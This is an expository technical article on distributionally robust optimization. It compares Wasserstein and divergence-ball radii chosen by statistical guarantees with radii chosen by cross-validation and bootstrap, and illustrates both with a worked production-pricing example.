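# Cross-validated and guarantee-based radii in distributionally robust optimization

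## What the radius does in distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of probability distributions and chooses the decision whose highest expected cost across the set is lowest. Operations researchers apply the method to inventories, investment portfolios and energy systems, and several standard penalties against overfitting in machine learning are special cases of it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

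Early work followed Scarf in using sets of distributions defined by moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, so the sets contain implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s, many researchers turned to sets containing all distributions within a given distance, called the radius, of the observed data. The radius determines how cautious the decision is. It can be derived from a statistical guarantee, but many users instead try several radii and keep the one whose decisions perform best on held-out data, which is usually much smaller.

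### Decisions made from data

Suppose a decision x costs c(x, z) when the uncertain quantity takes the value z. The source distribution is the distribution that generated the data, and the out-of-sample cost of x is its expected cost on new draws from that distribution. A decision-maker who knew the source distribution would minimize this expected cost. One who has only N past observations can instead minimize the average cost over them, which is called empirical optimization. Operations researchers call it sample average approximation, and machine-learning researchers call it empirical risk minimization.

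Take a firm that makes x units of a good at a production cost of x²/2 and sells them at a price z that it learns only afterwards. Its net cost is x²/2 − xz, a negative number when the firm makes a profit. Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, used the same cost as an example, drawing on the analysis of quadratic problems that Anderson and Philpott (2021) published in *Improving sample average approximation using distributional robustness*. If the mean price is μ, the expected cost is

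x²/2 − xμ = (x − μ)²/2 − μ²/2.

So the best output is μ, which has a cost of −μ²/2, and any other output raises the cost by half its squared distance from μ. Only the mean of the price distribution matters. Empirical optimization sets x = m, where m is the mean of the observed prices, giving an average cost of −m²/2 on the data.

This figure is too favorable on average. Suppose prices are uniform between 0 and 2, so the true mean is 1 and the variance is 1/3, and the firm observes five of them. Averaged over all possible datasets, the in-sample cost of the firm's chosen output is −0.533 and the out-of-sample cost is −0.467. The best attainable cost is −0.5, midway between them. In this problem the average gap equals the variance of the price divided by N, so it is 0.067 with five observations and less than 0.001 with five hundred.

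The bias has nothing to do with the quadratic form. For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true cost. Empirical optimization, however, searches for the minimum after the data are in, and the winning decision tends to be one whose costs happened to come out low in this particular sample. With E denoting the average over datasets, the argument is a chain of inequalities that Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, fit on one line:

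E[lowest sample average cost] ≤ lowest true cost ≤ true cost of the chosen decision.

The first inequality holds because the minimizing decision can adapt to each dataset, the second because no decision can beat the true optimum.

Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. They showed that a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are each worth zero and their estimates have independent, mean-zero normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Statisticians call the same effect overfitting.

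### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

The robust approach replaces the sample average by a worst case. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions over which the decision-maker takes the worst expected cost, and the problem becomes

minimize over x: the maximum of E_Q[c(x, z)] over all distributions Q in the ambiguity set.

The set is usually centered on the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each observation. Defining the set also requires specifying what "near" means.

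The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it to reshaping one pile of dirt into another at the lowest transport cost. Formally, it is the minimum of E|z₁ − z₂| over all joint distributions of z₁ and z₂ in which z₁ follows the first distribution and z₂ the second. A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the empirical one. (Some versions square the distance travelled, or raise it to another power, before averaging.)

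Suppose the firm's five observed prices are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so that m = 1. With a radius of 0.3, the ball contains the distribution in which every price is lower by 0.3. It also contains the one in which only the two highest prices fall, by 0.75 each, since the average movement is again 0.3. Both changes bring the mean price down to 0.7, and no distribution in the ball has a lower mean, because a mean cannot move further than the mass does on average. For an output x ≥ 0, low prices are the bad ones, so the worst expected cost is

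x²/2 − x(m − r) = (x²/2 − xm) + rx.

The bracket is the average cost on the data. The extra term rx is the radius times the steepness of the cost in z, so it adds r to the cost of each unit made. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2019 tutorial, prove that the radius times the steepest slope is an upper limit on the extra cost for any loss with bounded slope, and that shifting the observed points gives a lower limit. The two limits coincide here. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, states the exact formula for piecewise linear costs when the uncertain quantity may take any real value. In portfolio choice, Blanchet and colleagues similarly find that the worst expected return is the sample mean return minus a penalty that grows with the size of the positions.

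Minimizing the worst expected cost gives the robust output

x = max(m − r, 0).

With m = 1 and r = 0.3, the firm makes 0.7 units instead of 1, and the worst-case cost is −0.7²/2 = −0.245. If the true mean price is 1, the out-of-sample cost is 0.245 − 0.7 = −0.455, which is 0.045 worse than the −0.5 from making one unit. If the true mean is 0.7, the robust output is optimal, with a cost of −0.245, whereas making one unit would give a cost of −0.2. The two outputs have the same cost at a true mean of 0.85, so in this problem the robust output does better only if the true mean is more than half the radius below the sample mean.

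At either extreme of the radius, the method reduces to an older one. A radius of zero gives empirical optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible outcomes, the ball contains distributions that put all their mass on a single outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization. That method guards against the worst single outcome and ignores probabilities. The firm reaches the robust decision at a smaller radius, making nothing from r = 1 onward.

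### Divergence balls

A divergence ball contains distributions that reweight the observed data points without moving them. Its radius limits how uneven the weights may become, as measured by a divergence. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the general form, which applies a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 to the ratio of new to old weight at each point and averages the results using the old weights. Setting φ(t) = t log t gives relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

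Philpott works out the production example with total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in the weights. If that sum may be at most δ, the worst reweighting moves δ/2 of probability from the highest observed price to the lowest, as long as the highest price has at least that much weight. For the five prices above and δ = 0.2, the mean falls by 0.1 × (1.4 − 0.6) = 0.08, and the robust output is 0.92. The fall depends on the spread of the data. If the firm had seen the same price five times, no reweighting would lower the mean, whereas a Wasserstein ball with r = 0.3 would still lower it by 0.3. For the original five prices, no reweighting can bring the mean below 0.6, the lowest observed price.

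*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a ball defined by many common divergences, including relative entropy, excludes every distribution that gives probability to outcomes outside the support of the reference distribution. If the source distribution is continuous, as price distributions often approximately are, a relative-entropy ball of any finite radius around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) used this fact to argue for Wasserstein balls in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

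Still, a ball can be useful without containing the source distribution. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) note in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that worst-case costs over relative-entropy sets bound the out-of-sample cost with high probability, even for continuous distributions, and guard efficiently against the randomness of a finite sample. These bounds can fail under slight measurement noise, because two distributions that differ only by a tiny displacement may be infinitely far apart in relative entropy. Wasserstein balls handle such displacements well, but to protect equally against sampling randomness they may have to be larger than one would like. A radius of 0.3 in one distance is therefore not comparable to a radius of 0.3 in the other.

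### Certificates and the two ways to set the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the optimal worst-case cost as a certificate, an upper bound on the out-of-sample cost of the robust decision. The certificate's reliability is the probability, over datasets, that the bound holds. For the firm, the certificate at r = 0.3 is −0.245, so if the bound holds, the expected profit is at least 0.245 per period.

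Such a guarantee holds whenever the ambiguity set contains the source distribution, an event called coverage. The certificate is the largest expected cost of the robust decision over all distributions in the set, so under coverage it is at least the expected cost under the source distribution. Reliability is therefore at least the probability of coverage.

The certificate can hold even when the ball does not contain the true distribution. In the production example, it holds whenever the true mean price is at least m − r, a much weaker condition than the whole distribution being within r of the data. If prices are uniform between 0 and 2, the Wasserstein distance from the five observed prices to that distribution is 0.26, so a ball of radius 0.2 does not contain it. The certificate at that radius, −0.32, is still a valid upper bound on the true cost of the robust output, −0.48.

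High reliability is easy to achieve on its own. Bennouna and Van Parys observe that a prediction of infinite cost would satisfy any such guarantee, and the firm can reach a reliability of one by making nothing and promising a cost of zero. The aim is a low certificate that still holds with high probability. One way to pursue this aim is to choose the desired reliability, then use the sample size and assumptions about the source distribution to compute a radius large enough to secure it. The result is called a guarantee radius.

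A validated radius serves a different aim, low cost on held-out data from the source distribution. In cross-validation, the usual procedure, the analyst divides the data into several parts, computes the robust decision for each candidate radius on all parts but one, and records its average cost on the part left out. After repeating this with each part left out in turn, the analyst picks the radius with the lowest average cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend calibrating the radius by cross-validation or resampling because they consider their guarantee radius too conservative for practical use. Held-out data can also serve the first aim. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects radii by how often the certificate bounds the average cost of held-out batches.

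### Sampling error and distribution shift

So far, the firm has sold at prices from the same distribution as the prices it observed, so the only source of error was the finite sample. In this setting, the 2019 tutorial interprets the radius as the largest estimation error against which the decision-maker wants protection. But a firm that decides using last year's prices sells at next year's, which may come from a different distribution. The target distribution is the one under which the decision is used, and the target cost is the expected cost under that distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the source and target distributions.

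Shifts of this kind can be ordinary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Newsvendor under Mean-Variance Ambiguity and Misspecification*, tracked daily demand for a drinking-water product over a year. They computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean from each month's data, and the next month's mean fell inside it in 2 of 11 cases. Sampling error in the next month's mean explains some of the misses, but it cannot plausibly account for all nine, so demand had changed.

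More data help with only one of the two errors. The standard error of the firm's mean price is 0.26 with five observations and 0.026 with five hundred, while a fall of 0.3 in the mean price next year remains a fall of 0.3 however many of this year's prices the firm has recorded. Liu and colleagues obtain the same separation in their performance guarantee, where the estimation error vanishes as the sample grows and the shift term does not depend on the sample size. For Wasserstein balls it follows from the triangle inequality:

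distance(data, target) ≤ distance(data, source) + distance(source, target).

A ball whose radius is at least the sum on the right is guaranteed to contain the target distribution. The first term goes to zero as data accumulate, but the second does not change, and its size cannot be determined from a sample from the source distribution.

Yet a single radius often has to account for both sampling error and shifts between training and testing. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) introduces its Wasserstein ball for both purposes and says that the learned policy is protected whenever the true test distribution lies in the ball. That is correct, but whether the test distribution lies there depends on the size of the ball and the size of the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under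 Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing performance bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes the method more a remedy for overfitting than a protection against substantial shifts. They add that a radius that is too small may leave the target distribution outside the set, while a large one makes the decision more conservative.

A radius meant for sampling error should therefore shrink as N grows, while one meant for a shift should match the size of the shift, even with unlimited data. Both uses are called "robust", and the formula max(m − r, 0) is the same for both, so a radius of 0.3 gives 0.7 whether it accounts for a small sample or a falling market. To evaluate a rule for selecting a radius, we need to know which of the two errors it measures and, if it uses only data from the source distribution, where its allowance for a shift comes from.

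## Radii chosen so that a statistical guarantee holds

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with the first out-of-sample guarantee for Wasserstein balls. Their radius guarantees coverage, but it shrinks very slowly as data accumulate when a problem has many uncertain quantities. Later authors obtained smaller radii by proving that the certificate, or another useful property, holds without relying on coverage.

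### Covering the source distribution

The rule assumes that the N observations are independent draws from the source distribution, that the decision-maker will face that same distribution, and that the distribution has light tails, meaning that E[exp(|z|^a)] is finite for some a > 1. Bounded and normally distributed outcomes satisfy the last condition, but lognormal outcomes, a common model for asset prices, do not.

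Let d be the number of uncertain quantities, so that d = 1 for a firm with a single price. Under these assumptions, a 2015 theorem by Fournier and Guillin limits the probability that the data lie far from their source:

P(distance(data, source) ≥ r) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max(d,2)) for r ≤ 1.

For r > 1 the exponent of r is a instead of max(d,2), and the case d = 2 has a slightly more complicated formula. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on d, on a and on the value of E[exp(|z|^a)]. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the right-hand side equal to β, the probability of failure that the decision-maker will tolerate, and solve for the radius:

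r = [log(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/max(d,2)).

This formula applies once N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, which keeps r at or below 1. In smaller samples the exponent is 1/a.

The ball with this radius contains the source distribution with probability at least 1 − β. When it does, the certificate is valid, so the certificate's reliability is also at least 1 − β. This proof does not depend on any property of the cost function. Whenever the ball contains the source distribution, the worst-case cost of every other decision is also an upper bound on that decision's true cost.

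The exponent determines how much data the rule needs. For d = 10 it is 1/10, so a hundredfold increase in data divides the radius by 100^(1/10), or about 1.6, while a radius proportional to 1/√N would fall by a factor of 10. Halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many observations. Extra reliability increases the radius only slightly, because β enters through a logarithm. The constant c₁ must be at least 1, since the probability on the left of the inequality approaches 1 as r goes to zero, so cutting β from 5% to 0.5% raises the radius by at most 6% when d = 10.

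If β falls at a suitable rate as N grows, for example as exp(−√N), the certificate converges to the lowest true cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this for costs that grow at most linearly in z and show that it can fail for costs that grow faster. For example, suppose that every observation is 0 and the cost is z². A ball of radius r contains the distribution that moves a share r/k of the mass to a distance k. Its expected cost is rk, which grows without limit as k increases, so the certificate is infinite at any positive radius. A Wasserstein distance that squares the movements before averaging them excludes such distributions, which is why much of the later theory uses it.

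For a single bounded price, the firm can avoid the unknown constants. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, the share of observed prices below a level differs from the true probability by at most √(log(2/β)/(2N)) at all levels at once. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so for prices between 0 and 2 it is at most twice this amount. At 95% reliability, the radius is 1.21 with five observations and 0.12 with five hundred. A firm that has seen five prices with a mean of 1 would make nothing, because the radius exceeds the mean.

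### Divergence balls from goodness-of-fit tests

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a proposed distribution. It measures the discrepancy between the two and rejects the distribution if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold. An ambiguity set with a coverage guarantee can be read as the set of distributions that such a test does not reject. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn interpret their ball this way, with the Wasserstein distance as the test statistic and the radius as the threshold.

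For divergence balls, classical chi-square theory gives the radius. Suppose the price can take only K known values. When the number of observations N is large, 2N times the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If q is the 95th percentile of that distribution, a ball of radius q/(2N) has about a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities. With K = 5, q is 9.49, so 100 observations give a radius of 0.047.

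This radius falls as 1/N, but the largest possible drop in the mean price shrinks only as about 1/√N, because relative entropy behaves like a squared distance. In a small ball of radius r, the worst reweighting lowers the mean by about √(2r) standard deviations, which is √(q/N) here. If the firm has seen each of the prices 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 twenty times, the mean can fall by 0.087, or 3.1 standard errors. A one-sided 95% confidence limit for the mean lies only 1.6 standard errors below the sample mean, so even this ball is larger than a firm that cares only about the mean needs.

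The method fails for continuous outcomes, however large the sample, because a relative-entropy ball around the data never contains a continuous source distribution. Swapping the two distributions in the definition of relative entropy does not help. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn explain, every member of the ball must then give positive probability to each observation, and a distribution with a density gives each one probability zero.

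An analyst can group continuous outcomes into intervals and test the frequencies, but the guarantee then covers only the probabilities of the intervals. Other tests work for continuous outcomes without grouping, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the same statistic as the firm's calculation for a bounded price. An earlier method, robust sample average approximation, uses all distributions that pass a chosen test as its ambiguity set. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, its developers also recommended using data to calibrate the size of the set.

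### Why coverage requires such a large radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why their radius is too conservative in practice. First, the constants c₁ and c₂ come from a general proof, so the ball fails to contain the source distribution far less often than the stated β. Second, the formula for the radius does not depend on the observed data. Third, the certificate can hold even when the ball does not contain the source distribution.

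The firm with one price illustrates the last two points. Its certificate requires only that the true mean be at least m − r. If prices are uniform between 0 and 2, the certificate holds with 95% probability at a radius of 0.43 for five observations and 0.042 for five hundred, about a third of the coverage radii of 1.21 and 0.12. If prices could lie anywhere between 0 and 2 but in fact varied only between 0.9 and 1.1, the standard error of the mean would be a tenth as large, but the coverage radius for five hundred observations would still be 0.12.

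The firm loses a constant factor by requiring coverage when there is one price, but the loss grows with the sample size when there are many. This is because, by a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values for any function whose slope is at most one. Coverage therefore limits the sampling error of all such functions, including many that have no bearing on the decision. One of these is the distance from z to the nearest observation. Its average over the data is zero, but its average under a continuous source distribution in many dimensions is large, because N points leave most of the space empty.

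Suppose the firm sells ten goods whose prices are independent and uniform between 0 and 2. For any 1,000 observed price vectors, a new one will on average lie at least 0.82 from the nearest. With 100,000 observations, the bound is still 0.52. A ball with a radius below this bound cannot contain the source distribution, so a sharper concentration inequality could not justify a smaller radius. However, if each good has the production cost of the single-good example, the firm's expected cost depends only on the mean prices. With 1,000 observations, the vector of sample means typically lies about 0.06 from the true one.

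One remedy is to use a distance based on fewer functions. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick point out in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that the radius is of order 1/√N for the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance built from kernel functions. Other researchers have kept the Wasserstein ball and relaxed the requirement that it contain the source distribution.

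### Containing a distribution with the same optimal decision

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy proposed in 2016 that the ball need only contain some distribution under which the truly optimal decision is optimal, though that distribution may look quite different from the one that generated the data. Blanchet and colleagues explain the method in their tutorial. For a smooth, convex cost, a decision is optimal under a distribution when the derivative of the cost with respect to the decision averages zero. The Wasserstein profile function gives, for each decision, the lowest transport cost of turning the data into a distribution under which that decision is optimal. The analyst sets the size of the ball to the 95th percentile, over datasets, of the profile function at the truly optimal decision.

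For the single-good firm, the derivative is x − z, so an output x is optimal exactly when the mean price is x. The smallest change to the data that moves its mean from m to the true mean μ is to shift every price by μ − m. The required radius is therefore the 95th percentile of |m − μ|, or about 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.05 with 500 observations. For ten goods, the same reasoning gives a radius of 0.078 with 1,000 observations and 0.0078 with 100,000.

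In general the true optimum is unknown, and Blanchet and colleagues replace it with an estimate. The analyst

1. finds the empirical optimum and computes the covariance matrix of the cost derivatives there;
2. draws normal random vectors with that covariance;
3. converts each vector into a transport cost, using a formula for the large-sample limit of the profile function;
4. takes the 95th percentile and divides it by N.

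The resulting squared distance is of order 1/N, so the radius is of order 1/√N for any fixed dimension, and every quantity in it can be estimated from the data.

In one high-dimensional case, the method arrives at a rule that statisticians had already found by another route. Applied to linear regression with d predictors, it yields the square-root Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and a penalty weight of

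N^(−1/2) × π/(π − 2) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and α is the allowed probability of error. This agrees with the weight recommended in the statistics literature and does not depend on the variance of the noise. At α = 5%, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises it by only 45%.

Blanchet and colleagues also work out how the radius affects the decision in large samples. With a radius of order 1/√N, the robust decision approaches the optimum at the same rate as the empirical one, with a small bias toward decisions whose cost is less sensitive to the data. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the decision's error is of the same order as the radius, so with a coverage radius in d dimensions, halving the error takes about 2^d times as much data. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N, the difference between the robust and empirical decisions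 becomes negligible compared with sampling error.

The method's guarantee is asymptotic, which Gao considers a weakness because robust methods are most attractive when data are scarce relative to the dimension. The guarantee also concerns the optimal decision, not the cost, so the certificate may fail. Suppose the single-good firm also pays a random overhead with a standard deviation of 10, whatever its output. The overhead does not enter the derivative, so the radius with five hundred observations remains 0.05. But the average overhead in the data has a standard error of 0.45, far more than the robust penalty can offset, so the certificate holds in only about 56% of datasets.

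### Bounding the cost of every decision at once

Gao proved a version of the certificate directly, for finite samples and without relying on coverage. The worst-case cost of a decision exceeds its average cost on the data by roughly r times the steepness with which the cost varies with the data. Under suitable assumptions on the source distribution, the sampling error of the average cost is at most a constant times the same steepness divided by √N, because a cost that hardly changes with the data cannot fluctuate much from sample to sample. A radius of order 1/√N therefore makes the excess large enough to offset the sampling error.

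This settles the matter for one decision fixed in advance. The robust decision depends on the data, so the bound has to hold for all candidate decisions simultaneously, and this requires a larger constant when the set of cost functions is richer. The final result is that, with high probability,

true cost ≤ worst-case cost + a remainder of order 1/N

for every decision, up to logarithmic factors. The remainder means that the worst-case cost is not quite a certificate, but it is small compared with the robust penalty when N is large.

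Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that the 1/√N rate holds much more generally for decisions that act on the data through a weighted sum, such as portfolios and linear classifiers. The outcome of such a decision depends on a single number, the weighted sum, however many variables there are. Their bounds are restricted to decisions of this form, but they hold for Wasserstein distances of any order and for many criteria other than expected cost, including conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few percent of losses.

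Azizian and colleagues removed the remainder for more general decisions. They assume that the outcomes lie in a bounded convex set, that the costs are smooth, and that every cost function varies with the data. The firm would therefore have to rule out an output of zero, because its cost would not depend on the price. Under these conditions, the worst-case cost bounds the true cost of all decisions with high probability once the radius exceeds a minimum r_N of order 1/√N.

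Their theorem also has an upper limit on the radius, where the robust problem becomes degenerate. At this critical radius, the ball around the source distribution is large enough, for at least one decision, to move all the mass to that decision's worst outcome. For the single-good firm with uniform prices between 0 and 2, the worst price is 0, and moving all the mass there takes a root-mean-square distance of 1.15. For a radius r between the two limits, the bound also holds for target distributions whose squared distance from the source is at most r(r − r_N). At twice the minimum radius, this covers shifts of up to 1.4 times r_N.

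Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extended the exact bound to costs with kinks, which include those of most neural networks. They also state the constants. For data in a bounded set and a sufficiently large sample, the radius must exceed A/√N, where

A = 48(F + 1/λ)(I + 2/λ) + (2F/λ)√(2 log(2/β)).

Here F is the largest absolute cost, I measures the richness of the set of cost functions, and λ is a positive constant that depends on the problem and the source distribution. If F, I and λ were all 1, A would be 293 at 95% reliability, and the radius would fall below 1 only with more than 86,000 observations. Le and Malick measure the radius in units of the transport cost, so the rate also depends on that cost. When the transport cost is a squared distance, the corresponding distance is of order N^(−1/4), and a hundredfold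 increase in data divides it by 3.2 rather than 10.

Divergence balls allow a similar relaxation. Gao notes that Henry Lam studied how to calibrate their radius to recover the best available statistical guarantee. In the firm's problem, a relative-entropy ball of radius q/(2N) lowers the mean price by about √q standard errors. To bound the mean with 95% confidence, the firm therefore needs √q = 1.645, or q = 2.71, rather than the 9.49 from the goodness-of-fit test with five prices. With a hundred observations, this reduces the radius from 0.047 to 0.014. The argument does not require the ball to contain the source distribution, so it also applies to continuous prices. The guarantee again relies on a large sample, and when many features of the distribution affect the cost, bounding all decisions at once requires a larger q.

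### Learned centers and conformal radii

Guo also aims for coverage but tries to use a smaller ball. A statistical model predicts the source distribution, which can replace the empirical distribution as the center. A second model predicts the distance between the center and the source distribution from features such as the sample size and volatility. Split-conformal calibration then corrects this predicted radius using T earlier decision problems in which the true distance is known. For each earlier problem, the analyst subtracts the predicted distance from the true distance. The analyst then adds the k-th smallest difference to the new prediction, where k is (T + 1)(1 − β) rounded up.

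If the new problem and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, the ball covers the source distribution with probability at least 1 − β. This requires no tail constants, but at β = 5% a finite radius requires at least 19 earlier problems. Their source distributions must also be known well enough to compute the distance or a safe upper estimate of it. A firm with a single price history has no such collection, and Guo warns that cutting one time series into successive windows does not produce exchangeable problems.

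Guo tested the rule on 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems. By a numerical measure of distance, the conformal ball covered the source distribution in 95.5% of them, with an average radius of 10.0. A fixed radius with a similar purpose averaged 26.6 and covered it in 99.1%. The conformal ball's coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. Its smaller radius did not improve the decisions, because the robust penalty in this newsvendor problem is the same for every order quantity. A ball around the empirical distribution, with a radius computed by bootstrap resampling of the data, had lower coverage (91.1%) but also a lower average excess cost (0.68 against 1.22).

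In a second simulation of 4,000 portfolio problems, the bootstrap radius averaged 0.029, the conformal radius 0.138 and the fixed radius 1.119. The certificate held in every problem under all three rules, even though the bootstrap ball never covered the source distribution. The conformal ball covered it in 95% of problems. Both coverage figures rely on an approximate distance that was off by 25% on average in a small check against exact values. Average excess costs were almost identical under the three rules. Guo concludes that calibration can improve reliability but does not consistently give smaller radii or better decisions.

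Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two approaches on a simpler task, finding a threshold that a new observation will stay below with a probability of, say, 90%. Their basic conformal rule uses a higher percentile of the data. With 500 observations and 95% confidence, it takes the 95.5th percentile instead of the 90th. The robust rule keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius of

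(1/f) √(log(2/β)/(2N)),

where f is a lower bound on the density of the source distribution and the Wasserstein distance counts the farthest movement instead of the average one. For prices uniform between 0 and 2, f is 0.5 and the radius is 0.12. If the density falls to 0.05 anywhere in the range, the radius becomes 1.2.

Long and colleagues observe that the constant f is usually unknown, so users tune the radius in practice and lose the guarantee. The conformal threshold does not require f, but it does require a minimum number of observations. For a 90% threshold with 95% confidence, the basic rule returns an infinite threshold when there are fewer than 170 observations. A sharper version based on exact binomial probabilities returns one when there are fewer than 29. The robust threshold is finite at any sample size, and Long and colleagues find that with a well-tuned radius it can be more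 accurate than the conformal threshold in small samples with heavy tails.

### How much of the gap to validated radii remains

The 1/√N results remove most of the excess that comes from dimension. For the firm with ten goods and 1,000 observations, the radius falls from at least 0.82 under coverage to 0.078 under the profile method. A radius of 0.031 would be enough to make the certificate for the firm's own output 95% reliable, because only the error in mean prices along the direction of that output affects its cost. These radii are small because the problem is simple enough to calculate its constants. A general guarantee with the constants of Le and Malick can still require a larger radius than any practitioner would use.

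Even with an exact constant, there would be a gap between the guarantee radius and a validated radius, because the validated radius is chosen for low average cost and does not have to guarantee any level of reliability. In the ten-good problem, the robust rule shortens the vector of sample means by r. A little shortening helps because sampling error makes this vector slightly too long on average, and the average out-of-sample cost is lowest at a radius of about 0.95/N. With 1,000 observations this radius is 0.00095, about 1/80 of the profile radius, and with 100,000 it is about 1/800. For a single good, the radius with the lowest average cost is zero. Blanchet and colleagues also report a best radius of order 1/N for robust estimation of an inverse covariance matrix. In these problems, the guarantee radius has to cover the error of an unlucky sample, which is of order 1/√N, while the radius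 with the lowest average cost corrects only a bias of order 1/N.

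## Radii chosen by validation, and how much smaller they are

An analyst can use held-out data to look for the radius with the lowest out-of-sample loss or for one whose certificate has a chosen reliability. Aiming for reliability usually gives a larger radius.

### Holdout and cross-validation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe two ways to tune a Wasserstein radius for low cost. In the holdout method, the analyst

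1. splits the N observations into a training set and a validation set, for example 80% and 20%;
2. computes the robust decision from the training set for each candidate radius;
3. calculates the average cost of each decision on the validation set;
4. keeps the radius with the lowest average, along with the decision and certificate already computed from the training set.

The validation observations affect the final decision only through the radius. Cross-validation makes fuller use of them, because the analyst holds out each of the k parts (folds) in turn and then re-solves the robust problem with all N observations. The usual version picks the radius with the lowest average cost over the folds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead find the best radius in each fold and average the k radii.

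These versions of cross-validation can give different radii. Suppose the firm holds out each of its five prices, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, in turn. When it holds out 0.6, the other four average 1.1. The best output for the held-out price is 0.6, so the best radius in that fold is 0.5. Holding out 0.8 gives a best radius of 0.25. In the other three folds, the held-out price is at least the average of the rest, so the best radius is zero. The five radii average 0.15.

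The validation cost averaged over the five folds, however, is lowest at a radius of zero. The training means exceed the held-out prices in some folds by exactly as much as they fall short in others. This happens whenever the folds are equal in size, so the usual version selects empirical optimization unless the data are so noisy that making nothing looks better. Averaging the radii gives a positive result because a radius cannot be negative. A fold whose best output is higher than that of empirical optimization counts as zero, so it does not offset a fold whose best output is lower.

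In some problems, validation cannot distinguish between radii. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that in the newsvendor problem, all Wasserstein radii lead to the same decision if demand may take any real value, because the robust penalty does not depend on the order quantity. The validation costs are then equal, so the selected radius is arbitrary.

### Selecting for reliability

To reach a chosen reliability 1 − β, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by resampling the one at hand. The analyst

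1. draws N observations with replacement from the data, many times over;
2. uses the observations missing from each resample, a little over a third of the data, as its validation set;
3. computes the robust decision and its certificate from each resample for every candidate radius;
4. picks the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the average validation cost in at least a share 1 − β of the resamples;
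5. solves the robust problem with this radius on the original data.

For the single-good firm, this radius is about twice as large as necessary. The true cost of a decision is unknown, so the method compares the certificate with an average over roughly a third of the data. The noise in that average makes the certificate appear to fail more often than it does. With a target of 90%, the method gives a radius of about 2.8 standard errors of the mean price, which has an actual reliability of 99.7%. A radius of 1.3 standard errors would be enough to meet the target.

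*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses separate validation batches instead of resamples. In its simulations, a buyer pays 1 for each unit procured and 20 for each unit of shortage, and demand lies between 0 and 1. The method divides 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten. It selects the smallest candidate radius for which the average cost is no higher than the certificate in at least 90% of the batches. If no candidate passes, the method keeps doubling the largest one, up to a radius of 1. At that radius, the ball contains every distribution on the demand range, and the buyer can pass by procuring the maximum.

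As the paper notes, covering the average of a batch differs from covering the expected cost and from containing the source distribution. The difference is large for small batches. The average of ten outcomes fluctuates no matter how much data the analyst has, so the selected radius need not shrink to zero as N grows. For the single-good firm with prices uniform between 0 and 2, the radius levels off at about 0.23. Batches of a thousand would lower it to 0.023, so the batch size acts as a separate robustness parameter.

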